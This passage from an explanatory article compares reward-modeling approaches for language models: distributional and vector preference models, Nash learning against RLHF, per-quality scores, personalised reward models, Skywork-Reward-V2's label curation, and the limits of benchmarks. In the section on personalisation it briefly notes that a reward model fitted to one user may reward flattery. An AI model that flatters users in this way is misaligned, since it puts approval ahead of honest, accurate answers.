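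*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to larger models. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, and Bradley–Terry is a special case of the general approach. A version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a scalar model with 27 billion. Most of this advantage came from RewardBench and RMB. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the scalar model scored higher, 68.3% to 63.9%. The two started from different language models, so neither gap isolates the effect of using distributions.

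### Answers as vectors

The bell-curve model can't represent a cycle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a general preference model that can. It gives each answer a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and calculates a win rate from two answers' vectors. In the simplest case, the vectors are $(a_1,a_2)$ and $(b_1,b_2)$, and the log-odds that the first answer wins are

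$$s(a\succ b)=\lambda\,(a_1b_2-a_2b_1)$$

where $\lambda$ is a scale that depends on the prompt. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the two win rates always add up to 100%. If the last number in every vector is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the formula becomes $a_1-b_1$, which is Bradley–Terry.

For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A two-thirds of the time, the vectors can point in three evenly spaced directions:

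$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\,0.866),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.866)$$

The expression in brackets is then 0.866 for A against B, B against C, and C against A. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the log-odds are 0.693 each time, which gives the correct win rate of two-thirds. Longer vectors give a sum of several such terms, and with enough terms the sum can reproduce any win rates strictly between 0 and 100%.

A developer could instead put both answers into one model and have it predict the winner. This can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 runs, and the prediction can change with the order of the answers. A model that gives each answer a vector needs only ten runs, and the order doesn't affect its predictions.

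To test the model on cycles, the researchers constructed four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, which rates answers separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The vector model predicted every comparison correctly, while the scalar models got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. The paper likens the scalar results to random guessing, but a scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in a three-answer cycle right. If the test used each comparison equally often, the highest possible scalar score was 66.7%, which is close to the 62.9% that the best scalar model got. The experiment shows that vector models can learn cycles, but it doesn't show that people's preferences contain them, since the researchers constructed the cycles themselves.

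The researchers also compared the models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, vectors raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3%. With 8 billion parameters, they raised it from 90.6% to 91.9%. Accuracy at that size improved on chat but fell slightly on safety and reasoning. The vector results are the best from four vector lengths, so the comparison slightly favours the vector model.

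Finally, they trained chatbots with each kind of reward model. GPT-4-turbo judged the chatbots' answers against those of a reference model, and a length-controlled win rate corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers. The results after three rounds of training, with two training methods called SPPO and GPO, were as follows:

| Reward model size and training method | Win rate, scalar / vector | Length-controlled win rate, scalar / vector | Average length in tokens, scalar / vector |
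|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% / 45.6% | 40.0% / 36.1% | 2,136 / 2,498 |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% / 48.3% | 42.2% / 37.7% | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% / 41.6% | 42.6% / 39.5% | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% / 41.5% | 40.4% / 39.0% | 1,969 / 3,249 |

After correction for length, the scalar model was ahead of the vector models in all four comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues emphasise the vector models' higher uncorrected win rates, but that advantage seems to come from longer answers.

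### Training against a rival

If preferences form a cycle, no answer has the highest score, so a developer needs another goal for training. Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), treats training as a game between two language models:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the predicted chance that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from its rival $\pi'$. The developer wants the $\pi$ with the highest win rate against its strongest rival. A rival can be identical to $\pi$, in which case each wins half the time, so the highest win rate that any $\pi$ can guarantee is 50%.

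In the two-in-three cycle, suppose $\pi$ gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Against a rival that always gives A, $\pi$'s win rate is $\tfrac12+\tfrac16(c-b)$, because C beats A and A beats B. Against B it is $\tfrac12+\tfrac16(a-c)$, and against C it is $\tfrac12+\tfrac16(b-a)$. All three are at least one half only if $c \ge b$, $a \ge c$ and $b \ge a$, so $\pi$ must give each answer a third of the time.

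RLHF, by contrast, doesn't change how often the chatbot gives each answer, because the three scores are equal. If the chatbot started out giving A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, a rival that always gave C would still beat it 62% of the time after training. With Condorcet's three groups of raters, Nash learning gives each group its favourite equally often, while RLHF keeps whatever split the chatbot started with.

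This even-handedness disappears when one answer beats all the others. In the example where three of five raters rank the answers C, A, B and two rank them A, B, C, Nash learning always chooses C, even though two raters rank it last. RLHF chooses A, which nobody ranks last. Nash learning therefore follows majorities, and it represents minorities only when majorities conflict.

In practice, developers also limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, analyse a version in which both players pay for drifting:

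$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[U\right]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The two players are $\mu$ and $\nu$, the starting model is $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $U$ measures how strongly people prefer the first player's answer to the second's. If $U$ is always the difference between the two answers' scores, the solution is exactly the RLHF solution. If $U$ departs only slightly from such a difference, the Nash and RLHF solutions are close. The possible benefit of using Nash learning to represent cycles therefore depends on how far real preferences depart from a single score.

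Nash learning and RLHF can differ even without cycles if $U$ is based on the win rate instead of the log-odds. Suppose one of two answers wins 95% of the time and the weight on drift is 1. RLHF multiplies the odds of giving that answer by 19, but Nash learning multiplies them by only 1.6, because a win rate can't exceed 100% however strong the preference. A developer could narrow this difference by lowering the weight on drift in Nash learning, so the difference doesn't necessarily favor either method.

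Munos and colleagues compared RLHF with several versions of Nash learning on text summarisation, with PaLM 2, a Google language model, judging the summaries. Each version trained the model against a different opponent, which could be the current model, the starting model or a mixture of the two. Mixtures that gave the starting model a weight between 0.125 and 0.375 did best overall. This is encouraging, but the comparison used win rates, which Nash learning aims to maximise. The researchers also caution that Nash learning and RLHF used different learned preference models, whose quality could affect the comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of training against an opponent from that of a better preference model.

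### Separate scores and written criteria

A developer who knows which quality each label measures can train a separate score for each quality. Of the models Siththaranjan and colleagues trained, the helpfulness model was best at judging helpfulness and the harmlessness model was best at rejecting harmful answers, so keeping both scores would preserve both abilities.

The developer still has to combine the scores to choose an answer, and the weights can determine which answer is chosen, as they did with the candid and flattering answers. The developer can set the weights, let users set them, or fit them to overall preference labels. Fitting them to labels lets the raters' pooled preferences determine the trade-offs, as training a scalar model does, but the developer can inspect the resulting weights, while the trade-offs in a scalar model stay hidden.

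Separate scores have not clearly improved accuracy. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two closely related models on seven benchmarks. FsfairX gives a single score, and ArmoRM extends it with scores for several aspects of quality. ArmoRM averaged 67.4% and FsfairX 67.5%. ArmoRM did better on both versions of RewardBench and worse on the other five. But a benchmark that tests only whether a model picks the better answer doesn't measure whether the model makes its trade-offs visible.

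LMUnit also keeps qualities separate, by checking each answer against a written rubric, as a programmer runs tests on code. On RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the best LMUnit model scored 82.1%, compared with 84.1% for the 8-billion-parameter scalar model that Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained. LMUnit did better on factual accuracy (87.2% to 84.6%) and on questions with several acceptable answers (90.1% to 81.2%). The scalar model did better on mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions.

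The comparison between LMUnit and the scalar model shows that a scalar model can compete with rubrics on average, while rubrics may help where several answers deserve similar scores. It doesn't show which approach is better in general, because LMUnit had 72 billion parameters, nine times as many as the scalar model, and the two had different training data.

### Reward models fitted to individual users

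If raters disagree because they want different things, a developer could score answers separately for each user. Separate scores can satisfy both users in an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), where one prefers formal answers and the other prefers casual ones. Personalised reward models usually infer a user's taste from a few of their earlier choices.

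*P-GenRM* (2026) reports one of the stronger results with real people's choices. Its reward model writes several scoring schemes for a user, scores the answers with each and combines the scores. It can also use prototypes, which represent groups of similar users. On data from both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, P-GenRM was more accurate than several other personalised models and a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's labels. Its accuracy averaged 65.2% in an analysis across types of user.

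That figure is still low, although it is hard to know how much higher it could be without repeat choices from the same users. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, P-GenRM also writes out its criteria before scoring, so some of the gain could come from judging answers more carefully for everyone rather than from personalisation.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a comparison that would separate these effects. It predicts each user's choices with a score fitted to that user, then with a score fitted to a randomly chosen other user. The difference in accuracy measures the gain from using the user's own score. A score fitted to the whole population is a second baseline.

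Other evidence suggests that information about users doesn't always help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models with and without a profile of the user. Adding the profile lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model in all three domains, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version by 1.4 to 2.7 points. With about 1,000 examples in each domain, changes of this size could be due to chance. Without profiles, the smaller model was about 10 points more accurate than the larger one, so the choice of base model mattered far more than the profile.

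Many tests of personalisation don't involve real users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates models on three widely used benchmarks. Two construct users who care about different qualities, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models in different proportions. Such a simulated user has an exact score for every answer and chooses consistently. Good results show that a model can recover known differences from a few choices, but they don't show that real users differ in the same way or choose as consistently.

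A reward model personalised to one user still has a score that reflects trade-offs, such as kindness against accuracy, but these are based on that user's past choices. A user who rewards flattery may therefore get more of it. The developer has to decide which preferences to follow and when other people's interests should override them. This is easy for answer length but much harder for a request that could harm someone else.

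### Better labels for a single score

The strongest evidence for scalar models comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept the Bradley–Terry loss and improved the labels. They collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and used 26 million to train their main models.

The researchers selected the pairs in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of labels using search engines, AI assistants and code they could run. AI judges labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. After each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model and added more pairs like the ones it had got wrong. In the second stage, they used reward models and AI judges to filter the remaining millions of pairs without further human checks.

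| Scalar reward model | Parameters | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model | 8 billion | 69.1% |
| INF-ORM, best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, small | 1.7 billion | 75.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, large | 8 billion | 85.8% |

The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models started from the same family of language models, so most of the 17-point gain probably comes from the data. An experimental version also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and reached 88.6%.

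More labels alone did not produce this improvement. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the starting model. The gain also depended on what information and tools the human checkers had. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and letting them use outside tools increased it to 3.2.

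More complex reward models based on the earlier Skywork models did not do better than the original scalar model with 27 billion parameters, which averaged 71.2%. QRM, which predicts a distribution of scores, averaged 65.0%, and another modified version averaged 71.0%. The researchers note that this result may not apply to other models.

These results suggest that poor labels limited reward models more than the single score did, at least on these benchmarks, but the selection process may have made the remaining labels easier for a single score to fit. One filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with a scalar reward model trained on human-checked labels, and also with either the AI judges or the best scalar model so far. Such a filter removes mistakes but can also remove the preferences of people who disagree with the majority. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their guidelines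 for raters may not fully capture minority preferences, and that a single reward model may favour some kinds of answer over others.

### What benchmarks can detect

The benchmarks in this comparison have a similar limitation. They decide which answer is better in the following ways:

| Benchmark | Source of the correct choice |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs that researchers built semi-automatically and checked by hand |
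| PPE Preference | Human votes from Chatbot Arena |
| PPE Correctness and JudgeBench | Mostly questions with answers that can be checked |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings of each answer, with human checks |
| RM-Bench | Similar answers, some with small errors added |
| RewardBench v2 | New prompts, with one or more acceptable answers among several |

None of these designs tests whether a model can represent a cycle. A typical item involves picking the better of two answers or the best of several, and some set of single scores can always produce the correct choice. Where an AI model has rated each answer separately, the ratings are single scores. The vector model's gain on RewardBench must therefore come from something other than its ability to represent cycles, such as learning more easily from the same labels.

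Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores. A model that predicts a 55% win rate gets the same credit as one that predicts 95% if both choose the right answer, even though training a chatbot on their scores would change it by different amounts.

Benchmarks that record only the majority's choice can't show how poorly a single score serves the minority. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, and people all agree on 900 of them but split 60 to 40 on the other 100. A scalar model that always follows the majority scores 100%, although it is wrong for 40% of people on the contested pairs. If the benchmark used each person's own choices, the same model would score 96%, and a perfect personalised model 100%. The average would still make the difference look small, because the contested pairs are rare.

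PPE Preference uses individual votes but doesn't include who cast them. This limits the accuracy of every reward model without that information, not only scalar ones. If Chatbot Arena's voters agree with one another 73% of the time, as OpenAI's raters did, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2's best two models scored 77.3% and 79.8%. They may already be near the limit, which would leave little room for a richer model to show an advantage.

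High benchmark scores for reward models don't guarantee better chatbots either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that when reward models improved from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench, their scores on other benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. Scores on RMB and both parts of PPE have been more strongly linked to chatbot performance after training, but that performance is often measured by similar judgements of overall quality.

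A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason, because with only two options it can easily be right by luck. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied AI judges that write a critique before choosing between two answers. They compared each critique with one that a person had written for the same pair. Typically, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with a flawed critique, and for one small model 44% did.

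When the researchers also rewarded judges for making the same main points as the human critiques, they chose the right answer more often than judges trained on preference labels alone. Written reasons therefore contain useful information that the labels leave out. But the method treats one person's reasons as the standard, so a judge could lose credit for giving a reason that another rater would have given.
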